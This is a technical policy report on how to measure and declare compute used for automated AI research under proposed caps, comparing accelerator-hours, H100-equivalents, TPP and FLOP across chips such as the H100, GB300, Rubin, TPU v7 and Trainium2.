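# Units of account for declaring AI research compute across different chips

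## What a declaration of research compute has to measure

Compute is the chip time and arithmetic used to train and run AI models. In 2026 several AI policy groups proposed slowing automated AI research, which is research that AI agents carry out themselves. Under these proposals, developers would declare how much compute they use for such research and keep it under a cap. The declaration needs a unit of account because the chips differ greatly. A large developer may run its research agents on Nvidia's H100 from 2022, Nvidia's newer and much faster GB300, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips in the same week. It has to report one total that an outsider can compare with the cap.

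AI developers commonly use more than one type of chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much compute each leading developer uses, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Anthropic divides its work among Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, and that Trainium2 plausibly made up over half of its fleet in late 2025. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on research compute, and its sample log lists jobs on GB200, TPU v7, Trainium2 and H100 chips in adjacent rows. Each row has its own count of GPU-hours, and the company must then combine these counts into one figure.

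People want that figure because compute is one of the main inputs to automated research. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. An AI agent is a running copy of a model, so a developer with twice the chips can run roughly twice as many agents. Chips are also physical objects, which makes them easier to count than ideas or talent.

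In the domestic version of the scheme, companies would make the declarations. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants them to report regularly how they use their compute and third-party auditors to verify the reports, ideally with government support. Dean and Larsen suggest a public disclosure every two weeks. In the international version, a government would make declarations to its treaty partners. The political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each side can tell that the others are complying, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

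Every declaration of research compute requires separate judgements about which jobs count as research and how big each job was. The unit of account affects only the judgement of size.

### Chips, operations and precision

Accelerators, such as the H100, the TPU and Trainium, are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. As Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, most of their work is matrix multiplication, which consists of many small multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is one operation. FLOP, for floating-point operations, is the number of operations a job took, and FLOP/s is the number a chip can do in a second. The first is an amount and the second is a rate, like litres and litres per minute, but people often confuse them because the abbreviations look alike. A limit on what a developer may do in a fortnight concerns an amount, while a limit on what a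 building may contain concerns a rate.

Precision, or bit length, is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number in an operation, commonly 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less exact but the arithmetic faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rough rule that halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. A count of operations therefore means little without its precision. An H100, for example, can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but only about half as many at 16 bits.

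That 1,979 trillion is a peak rate, the highest the chip can reach in theory. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on an online forum, gives as its first caveat about FLOP/s that datasheets list the peak and real workloads fall short of it. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job reaches. According to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, either the speed of computation or the memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its own memory) can limit it.

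Memory bandwidth does not rise in proportion to arithmetic speed. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by SemiAnalysis, gives a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 and 4.8 for its successor, the H200. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit arithmetic rates, so it counts an H200 as exactly one H100, even though the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

The H200's extra memory bandwidth helps a research agent considerably. Much of a developer's research compute goes to inference, which means running models it has already trained. Dean and Larsen's examples are evaluations, internal coding agents, and the trial answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads its whole input in a single pass, processing many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, the model writes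 its output one token at a time. Each new token takes a full pass over the model's weights, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. An H100 and an H200 should therefore finish prefill in about the same time, but the H200 should decode faster.

### From chip-hours to operations

One identity connects these quantities:

operations executed = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds, since peak rates are per second. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s for a day on training experiments and reaches 40% utilisation. That day it also runs 1,000 GB200s on agents that spend most of their time in decode, and reaches 10%. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, based on peak 8-bit rate.

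| One day's work | 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation | 1,000 GB200s at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| H100-equivalent hours | 24,000 | 60,720 |
| 8-bit operations possible at peak | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit operations executed | 6.8 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²² |

The two groups of chips have equal accelerator-hours. The GB200s have two and a half times the capacity but did over a third less arithmetic. All three comparisons are correct, though the utilisation rates are invented for the example. The ranking by capacity and the ranking by arithmetic disagree in this way whenever a faster chip does work that leaves its arithmetic units idle. A low count of operations also doesn't mean that little research took place, since a coding agent in decode may be doing exactly the work the cap is meant to limit.

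A declaration could use any of four units, which cover different parts of the identity. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator assigned to a task for one hour, whatever it computes, so it counts only chips and hours. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a chip's performance divided by that of one H100, on a measure the declaration must state. Total processing performance (TPP), the score used in US export controls, is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. FLOP at a stated precision can cover every part of the identity, including utilisation. H100e and TPP describe chips rather than work, so a declaration of use has to multiply them by hours.

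A declaration of research compute has to specify what it counts as well as the unit. It could count installed capacity (the chips present), allocated hours (the chip time assigned to a task) or executed operations (the arithmetic done). Dean and Larsen's example disclosure lists 7% of compute as idle, a category that covers spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. That 7% would count toward installed capacity but not toward hours allocated to research.

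According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so either developer could truthfully declare an enormous number of allocated hours and almost no chips of its own. To match the hours against hardware, an auditor would need figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Even with those figures, it would be unclear whether to count some chips, because cloud companies also run the developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI reckons that including or excluding this compute can change its estimates for the two developers by around 10 to 25%.

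### Five tests for a unit

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, argues that when laws apply only above a threshold of cost or compute, technical ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes that can undermine them. Declarations of research compute face the same risk, so the unit they use should pass five tests. It should track what the cap is meant to limit, allow totals across chip types, let an outsider check it, remain usable as new hardware appears and be hard to game.

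Tracking is the most important of these and probably the hardest to pass. A research cap is meant to limit research, and arithmetic is only a proxy whose accuracy can change quickly. Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, combined chip sales data with an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Under a cap set in 8-bit H100e, a developer whose fleet followed the trend could therefore have run nearly 80% more agent work at the end of the year than at the start with the same declared compute. Large training runs depend more on arithmetic, so the same unit might track them tolerably well.

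Adding up compute across chip types requires a conversion ratio for each type, the number by which an hour on that chip is multiplied to express it in the common unit. Counting chips sets every ratio at one, and the error grows as designs change. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the compute it shipped doubled. The average TPU it shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter. With a good ratio, the declared total would stay about the same if a developer moved a job from one chip type to another. Ratios based only on peak rates cannot guarantee this. If one chip outperforms another by different factors on prefill and on decode, no single ratio is right for both.

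In Lifland's account, auditors must confirm both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that there is no hidden compute. Some terms of the identity are easier to check than others. An inspector can count chips on site and look up their peak rates in a datasheet. The hours come from the developer's own scheduling records, and utilisation comes from measurements inside machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Each further term brings the figure closer to the work done but makes it harder for an inspector to confirm, which is the main reason no unit is clearly best.

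Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute shows how little an outsider can establish. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert that into chips, Epoch AI had to infer from Nvidia's sales which Nvidia models OpenAI was using, and judge whether the figure covered only the computing equipment or the whole facility. It estimated 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. If a treaty had set a ceiling of 1.5 million H100e, an outsider could not have said with confidence whether OpenAI was above it.

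Any unit tied to old hardware becomes outdated as chips improve. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, by Epoch AI's figures, so a cap fixed in accelerator-hours would permit about four times as much arithmetic after three years if the developer kept buying current chips. Precision has also fallen, from 32 bits to 8 or 4. According to Peake's chronology of Nvidia's chips, the company introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100's generation and 4-bit with the next, Blackwell. The H100 therefore has no native 4-bit speed to use as the denominator for an H100e at that precision, and somebody has to choose one. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision are now spent. If that is right, this problem may not recur often, though its effects have yet to spread through the fleets now in use.

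Writing a cap as a percentage doesn't prevent gaming, because the units cancel in the fraction only if all the chips are alike. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the proposal, estimate the effect of a 15% cap on research. A developer under such a cap might have 3,000 GB200s and 17,000 Trainium2s, all in constant use, and do its research on the GB200s while serving customers from the Trainium2s. Research would then take 15% of the accelerator-hours, exactly at the cap, but 40% of the compute on Epoch AI's ratios of 2.53 H100e for a GB200 and 0.66 for a Trainium2. The developer would not have lied about anything, and it might well have given its researchers the best chips anyway.

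Declaring in H100e would prevent that manoeuvre but allow a subtler one. If the ratios rest on 8-bit peak rates, a developer can move its agents from H100s to H200s and gain memory bandwidth without increasing its declared compute. Larsen and Dean would weight jobs by "quality-adjusted GPU-hours" in their totals rather than count raw chip time, and they want each company to publish its conversion ratios with every disclosure. Publishing the ratios would at least let readers recalculate the total with different ones and check whether the company was still under the cap.

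## Definitions: what each unit counts and leaves out

To declare accelerator-hours, a developer only has to count its chips and time their use, though counting chips is harder than it looks. The other three units also need a rate of arithmetic, and most of the potential disagreement is over which rate to use.

### Accelerator-hours

For each job, the developer multiplies the number of accelerators assigned by the hours the job held them, then adds up the results:

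accelerator-hours = Σ (accelerators × hours)

Every accelerator counts as one, whatever its generation, and an hour spent waiting for data adds as much as an hour of work.

For each job, the developer would record the chip model, the number of chips, the start and end times, and whether the job was research. Its scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, already holds most of this. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses the term "compute accounting" for a provider's estimate of how much compute a customer consumed on a cluster. The estimate is useful even if the provider can't tell what the customer was running, because the customer's total is an upper bound on the compute used for any single workload and for research as a whole. But this bound would rarely show whether a developer had kept to a research cap,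 since a developer that serves millions of users will have a total far above the cap.

Jobs that share a chip need a separate rule. If two jobs run on one accelerator for an hour, the developer could log one hour in total or one hour for each job. It could also divide the hour according to how much each job used the chip, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that current tools can't measure a GPU's utilisation separately for several processes.

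"Accelerator" can mean either a die or a package. A die is one piece of silicon, and a package is the unit a buyer installs, which may hold several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two dies in one package, and Nvidia named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 packages inside. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the number in the name would count dies starting with the next generation, Rubin (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*). Rubin also has two dies per package, so a rack with the same 72 packages would become an NVL144. By its 2026 conference, Nvidia had gone back to counting packages (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, 2026), and its specifications now list a Vera Rubin NVL72 with 72 GPUs.

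Nvidia has used two conventions for counting accelerators, one by package and the other by die. A rack with 72 two-die packages, running for a day, produces 1,728 accelerator-hours by the first and 3,456 by the second. Rubin Ultra would widen the gap, because Nvidia planned it with four dies per package. The rack announced as NVL576 has 144 packages, so it would produce either 3,456 or 13,824 accelerator-hours a day.

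The count for Google's TPUs can depend on whether software treats a chip as one device or two. Google (2025) describes Ironwood, also known as TPU v7, as its first TPU with two compute dies. In the programming framework JAX, each Ironwood chip appears as two devices, one for each die, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, the two cores in the older TPU v4 and v5p shared one memory space. A developer that moved from v5p to Ironwood and kept counting devices in JAX could therefore go from one device per chip to two, doubling its declared hours per chip without noticing. Dean and Larsen's sample log has a row for TPU v7, and a reader would need to know whether it counts chips or devices.

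An hour on any single chip counts as one accelerator-hour, regardless of the chip's size or performance. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, lists the Cerebras WSE-3, a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. Its memory bandwidth is about 5,800 times that of an H100, and Dean puts its cost at two to three million dollars, compared with $40,000 for an H100.

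At the other end, chip designers have been adding matrix units to ordinary processors (CPUs), and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that several recent models were fast enough to fall under US export controls on AI chips. It also reports that Naver, a South Korean cloud company, was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Intel CPUs for some AI applications. A declaration therefore needs a lower limit on what counts as an accelerator. Dean counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre of die, a cutoff just below Nvidia's A100, from the generation before the H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) leaves CPUs and consumer GPUs out of scope.

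Counting packages is probably the best rule, because an inspector can see packages and can't easily see dies. However, the compute per unit grows whenever a manufacturer fits more silicon into a package. Dean projected in 2025 that Rubin would perform about six times as well as the H100, and attributed a factor of roughly 2.4 to its larger silicon area. If the cap counted dies, adding dies to a package would no longer increase the compute allowed under the cap, although making each die faster still would.

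### H100-equivalents

An H100e figure is a ratio of two rates on the same measure, here written *m*:

H100e on measure *m* = chip's rate on *m* ÷ H100's rate on *m*

A developer would apply this conversion ratio to its accelerator-hours. The ratio leaves out whatever *m* doesn't capture, and it also leaves out utilisation because the rates are normally peak rates from datasheets.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) using their peak dense rate at 8 bits. Ironwood's rate is 4,614 trillion operations per second and the H100's is 1,979 trillion, so one Ironwood chip counts as 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI prefers a reference chip to a total number of operations per second because readers find it easier to grasp. It chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8 bits because it understands that major developers now use 8-bit formats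 widely for both inference and training.

Epoch AI has changed the measure behind the H100-equivalent (H100e) without changing the unit's name. Its earlier estimate, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), compared chips at 16 bits, where the H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second. By January 2026, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e, the measure was 8-bit operations. If a treaty or statute had used "H100-equivalents" and left the precision to common usage, its meaning would have changed between those two publications.

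A change of measure also needs a rule for chips that lack the new precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip without 8-bit support at its 16-bit rate. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no faster 8-bit mode would therefore count as one H100e on the 2024 measure and half an H100e on the 2026 measure. The 2026 figure is fair for 8-bit work, which the chip would have to do at its 16-bit speed, but it would undercount the chip by half for 16-bit training experiments.

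Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027 used a third measure, TPP (processing performance), on which the H100 scores about 15,800. Dean considered TPP most directly relevant to training compute but "a strong proxy for inference compute too". However, to estimate how many copies of a model a leading company could run for automated research, Dean used memory bandwidth, which is usually the limit in decode. The unit for that estimate is the H100-bandwidth-equivalent, or H100-Be.

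Switching to bandwidth doubles the count for the imagined company's research agents. Dean assumes that by 2027 the company has its own inference chip, which equals 100 H100s in processing performance and 200 in bandwidth. In the first quarter of 2027, the 6% of its compute that runs research agents comes to 400,000 H100e or 800,000 H100-Be. A cap of 500,000 "H100-equivalents" on research agents would therefore permit the whole programme if counted in H100e but not if counted in H100-Be. Dean's choice of bandwidth here is decent evidence that processing performance is a weaker proxy than the earlier remark suggests, at least for chips designed for inference.

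The denominator can also vary, because Nvidia sold more than one version of the H100. Dean uses 3.6 terabytes per second as the H100's bandwidth, halfway between the figures for two versions, and calculates that the H200 has 1.3 times that bandwidth. With the 3.35 terabytes per second that SemiAnalysis lists, the ratio is 1.43. A declaration should name the exact version of the H100 it uses.

Finally, totals in H100e can cover different sets of chips, as three kinds of Epoch AI figures show. Its sales figures cover chips that manufacturers have delivered, some of which may not yet be running. Its ownership figures allocate chips to the companies that own them, and its estimates for AI developers cover compute that they use but mostly don't own. A developer declaring in this unit would therefore have to record its chip-hours by chip model and state the measure, the version of the H100, the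 source of each rate and the rule for missing precisions. None of this is burdensome, and a regulator could set most of it in advance by publishing one table of ratios.

### Total processing performance

TPP has something that H100e lacks, an official definition. The US Commerce Department wrote it for export controls, and the text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

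TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. In a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, D = A × B + C. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because this counts as two operations. Datasheet figures usually include the doubling, so a declarant who starts from one should multiply it only by the bit length. Doubling it again would overstate the chip's performance by a factor of two.

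For the H100 at 16 bits, the datasheet rate is 989 trillion operations a second, or 494.5 MacTOPS:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The small difference comes from rounding in the datasheet, and people usually quote both as about 15,800. In the Bureau's own example, a chip likewise reaches the control threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

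Technical notes cover cases that the formula leaves open. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different bit lengths, the longer one counts, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input is a 16-bit operation. The bit length of the running total C doesn't matter, although chips often keep it at a higher precision than the inputs. Integer and floating-point operations count the same. The peak is the highest value that the manufacturer claims in its documentation.

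The rate must also be the dense one, which assumes that the chip performs every multiplication. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the faster, sparse rate that results. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, for example, list 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for "inference" and 35,000 trillion for "training". A developer declaring research inference could easily choose the inference figure, but a footnote identifies it as sparse, so the developer would need to use the training figure, which is dense.

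If a chip has several processing units, the declarant adds up their total processing performance (TPP). The official sum covers only one integrated circuit, since an export officer decides about one product at a time. A declaration of research compute would have to add up TPP across the whole fleet, which is easy because TPP is additive. The developer can count either dies or packages, provided it uses the TPP of whichever it counts. A package with two identical dies has twice the TPP of one die, so the fleet's total is the same either way. The same is true of H100-equivalents (H100e).

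CSET had to calculate TPP for many CPUs whose makers published no suitable rate. It multiplied the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The clock speed could be either the base clock or the higher "boost" clock, and the Bureau had given no guidance on which to use. A hypothetical processor with 64 cores and 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle would have a TPP of about 3,150 at a base clock of 3.0 gigahertz and about 4,090 at a boost clock of 3.9 gigahertz. Only the second figure exceeds Dean's threshold of 4,000. An AI developer that designs its own accelerators and publishes nothing about them would face the same choice, and would have an incentive to use the lower figure.

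TPP leaves out memory, so an H100 and an H200 have the same TPP despite their different memory. The same export rule measures memory bandwidth only for high-bandwidth memory as a separate product, and it exempts memory that shares a package with a processor. TPP also leaves out utilisation. The natural unit for declaring use is the TPP-hour, and an H100 assigned to research for an hour would count as about 15,800 TPP-hours. Epoch AI, which uses TPP to compare chips' performance per dollar, expresses it in bit-operations per second. On that reading, an H100-hour is 5.7 × 10¹⁹ bit-operations that the chip could have done, whether or not it did them.

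### FLOP at a stated precision

A developer can calculate the number of operations from the hardware, using the identity already given, or from the model, by working out how many operations its architecture requires. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on training compute include both approaches, and Erben and colleagues explain how each works.

In a language model, the cost of processing one token is roughly two operations for each active parameter. Parameters are the numbers a model has learned, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token (many large models switch on only some of their parts each time). Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again. For *N* active parameters and *D* tokens:

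training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × *N* × *D*

Most laws on AI compute concern training, but a research cap would need the inference formula at least as often as the training formula. Suppose a developer's coding agents run on a model with 200 billion active parameters and read and write 10 billion tokens in a day. This takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, whether the developer uses 23 H100s at full 8-bit utilisation or 234 at 10% utilisation. A model-based count therefore needs no information about chips, but it does require the parameter count, which developers often regard as a trade secret.

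Both formulas omit attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones and needs more compute as the text gets longer. In training, this omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. They advise using more detailed formulas if training shifts to sequences above 100,000 tokens. Coding agents often work with inputs that long, so the simple inference formula may undercount their compute.

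A total operation count without the precision used doesn't show how much chip time the work took, yet the existing standards for training compute count operations equally at every precision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, an industry guide, recommends this because the number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues agree and add that models trained with the same FLOP at different precisions differ only marginally in capability.

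For a research cap, the choice is less clear. If a developer moves its agents from 16 bits to 8, the model still needs the same number of operations, so the FLOP count doesn't change, but chip-hours and TPP-hours both fall by about half. FLOP is the better unit if the cap is meant to limit the research done, and TPP-hours if it is meant to limit the hardware resources used. Declaring FLOP separately for each precision would let a reader calculate both.

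Declaring each precision on a separate line still requires conventions for work that mixes them. Many training runs mix precisions, and Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* classes them by the lower one, because most of the computation uses it. If 16-bit training and 8-bit inference share a chip, the usual utilisation measurement doesn't separate them, so Erben and colleagues would apply the peak rate of the smallest format to everything, which deliberately errs on the high side.

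Newer formats make the bit length slightly uncertain. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, too few to cover the range that a model needs. Block formats therefore give a group of numbers a common scale factor. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, sixteen 4-bit numbers share an 8-bit scale, so the chip stores an average of 4.5 bits for each. In the related MXFP4 format, the group has 32 numbers and the average is 4.25. Under the export rule, the inputs to the multiplication determine the bit length. The chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers and applies the scales to groups of products, so the natural reading is 4 bits, although the technical notes don't mention scale factors. Counting 4.5 bits instead would raise the chip's 4-bit TPP by 12.5%. The headline rate also leaves out the few extra multiplications per group that scaling requires. Declaring the format as well as the number of bits would remove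 most of this ambiguity.

Emulation, which builds one high-precision operation out of several lower-precision ones, has a larger effect on the count. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, while BF16, a common 16-bit format, has 8. A program can therefore split each 32-bit number into three BF16 numbers and replace one 32-bit multiplication with nine 16-bit ones, multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of the other. This raises a plain count of operations ninefold and a count weighted by bit length 4.5-fold (9 × 16 against 1 × 32). Emulation matters more for scientific simulation than for AI, where most arithmetic is matrix multiplication at 16 bits or fewer. But a rule still has to specify whether to count the original 32-bit multiplication or the nine that replace it. Otherwise, a developer's total could change ninefold with a software update.

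A unit can count either the operations that the model requires or the operations that the hardware performs. In training, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. If they recompute everything, the hardware does one extra forward pass, which raises the operation count by a third, from 6*ND* to 8*ND*. The Frontier Model Forum excludes such recomputation because it adds nothing to the model's capability. In inference, many systems generate text faster by having a small model draft several tokens and a large model check them, and some of the work goes into drafts that are rejected. Counters on the chip would include all this extra work, whereas a formula based on parameters and output tokens would not.

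The standards for training compute have other exclusions that would defeat the purpose of a research cap. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model. Erben and colleagues leave out failed experiments and, in most cases, the inference that produces synthetic training data. These exclusions make sense for measuring what went into one finished model, but failed experiments and synthetic data are a large part of AI research. A regulator could use the standards' arithmetic for a research declaration but would have to drop the exclusions.

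Utilisation is the other weak point. The Frontier Model Forum accepts chip-days multiplied by peak rate as a valid approximation, with no adjustment for utilisation. Erben and colleagues report that training typically reaches 20 to 60% of peak, so this approximation overstates the operations by a factor of about 1.7 to 5. Two developers could do identical work, follow the same guidance and declare totals that differ by a factor of five. When utilisation is included, the hardware-based and model-based estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest combining them by taking the harmonic mean. This gives a lower figure than the ordinary average (1.33 rather than 1.5 for estimates of 1 and 2), which would favour the declarant under a cap.

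A developer declaring FLOP would have to keep the most records: chip-hours by type, the precision of each job, measured utilisation, and, for a cross-check, parameter and token counts. Keeping logs is a burden at the largest scale. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of a log for each GPU. Some records would also be unavailable. If a developer's researchers use another company's model over the internet, the developer knows how many tokens it bought but not how many operations they took.

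### When the units agree

For a long time people could be casual about the choice between 16-bit H100e, 8-bit H100e and TPP, because the three gave nearly the same answer. The reason is the rough rule that halving the precision doubles a chip's rate. Let *R*(*b*) be a chip's dense peak rate at bit length *b*, in trillions of operations per second. If the chip follows the rule exactly, then

(*b*/2) × *R*(*b*/2) = (*b*/2) × 2*R*(*b*) = *b* × *R*(*b*)

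The left side is the TPP at half the bit length and the right side is the TPP at the full length. TPP is therefore the same at every precision, and we can call it *K*. It follows that *R*(*b*) = *K*/*b*. If the H100 obeys the same rule with its own constant *K*ₕ, the chip's H100e at any precision is

(*K*/*b*) ÷ (*K*ₕ/*b*) = *K*/*K*ₕ

Because the bit length cancels, the 16-bit ratio, the 8-bit ratio and the ratio of TPPs are all equal, which is why Epoch AI can write that the choice doesn't matter in most cases. The possible FLOP at a stated precision also follows from TPP, as TPP × 10¹² × seconds ÷ *b*. Even then, accelerator-hours are not proportional to the other measures unless all the chips have the same *K*.

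Chips that break the pattern separate the units again. Let *s* be a chip's speed-up from 16 bits to 8, so that *s* = 2 is the regular case. Its 8-bit H100e is then *s*/2 times its 16-bit H100e. TPP follows whichever precision gives the higher score. For a chip that exactly matches the H100 at 16 bits, the results are:

| Speed-up from 16 bits to 8 | 16-bit H100e | 8-bit H100e | H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
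| 1 (no faster 8-bit mode) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 (the regular pattern) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.375 (Rubin's speed-up) | 1 | 2.19 | 2.19 |

The speed-up in the last row is real. Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion dense operations a second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 and 35,000 trillion at 4. Throughput doubles from 8 bits to 4, as usual, but rises more than fourfold from 16 to 8. Rubin's TPP is therefore 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at the lower precisions, and the official notes use the higher figure. One Rubin GPU counts as about 4.0 H100e on Epoch AI's old measure and 8.8 on its current one.

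Whichever basis a cap uses, some research on Rubin will be miscounted. With 16-bit H100e, a developer that moved its 8-bit agents from H100s to Rubin could do more than twice as much arithmetic for the same declared total. With 8-bit H100e or TPP, the agents would be counted correctly, but a 16-bit training experiment would use more than twice as much of the allowance on Rubin as on an H100. The developer could then keep its older chips for 16-bit experiments and run the agents on Rubin.

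## Datasheet arithmetic: one mixed fleet in every unit

How far the units diverge depends on which chips a developer owns. The table below covers six accelerators and uses the makers' specifications where possible. Rates are for dense computation, in trillions of floating-point operations per second, and TPP follows the export rule.

| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP |
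|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 15,832 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 2,368 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 140,000 |
| TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 192 | 7.38 | 36,912 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | none | 96 | 2.9 | 10,672 |

The H100 figures are for the SXM version on Nvidia's product page, and "GB300" means one of the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack. The TPU v7 figures come from Google Cloud and the Trainium2 figures from AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture*. Google and AWS give memory in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes, but Google also gives the same figure of 192 in "GB", so the table lists their figures unconverted.

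The H20 is a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The figures in its row come from the trade press rather than an Nvidia datasheet. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* give the same numbers, although Wccftech describes the 8-bit rate as integer and TweakTown as floating-point.

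Huawei's Ascend 910C has no row because the available figures are second-hand and incomplete. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis of export policy, gives Nvidia's H200 about 32% more processing power than the 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. Those ratios imply that the 910C delivers roughly 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 3.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, or 0.76 H100e by 8-bit rate and 0.96 by bandwidth.

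### Finding the dense rate

Nvidia's H100 page lists sparse rates, marked with an asterisk, of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. According to Nvidia's datasheet, the rates are half as high without sparsity. The sparse 16-bit rate is therefore the same number as the dense 8-bit rate, and a declarant who copied it from the wrong row would be off by a factor of two without noticing. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 990 trillion for dense 16-bit work, which agrees with the table.

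Halving the sparse rate doesn't always give the dense rate, however. For the GB300 rack, Nvidia lists 1,440 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second with sparsity and 1,080 quadrillion without, so halving the first figure would understate the dense rate by a third.

Nvidia also publishes conflicting figures for the GB300. The specifications for the Nvidia DGX GB300, a packaged version of the rack, list 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second "without sparsity", which is 10,000 trillion per GPU. In a technical article on the chip, Nvidia lists 5,000 trillion dense and 10,000 trillion sparse. The lower dense figure is almost certainly correct, because Nvidia elsewhere describes the dense 4-bit rate of 15,000 trillion as three times the 8-bit rate. A developer that relied on the DGX page would count each GB300 as 5.05 H100e instead of 2.53.

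AWS's published figures for Trainium2 also conflict. Its documentation gives a sparse rate of 2,563 trillion operations per second, while its launch announcement, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference*, gives 5,200 trillion at 8 bits. Both put the dense 8-bit rate at about 1,300 trillion, so declaring dense rates would avoid the conflict.

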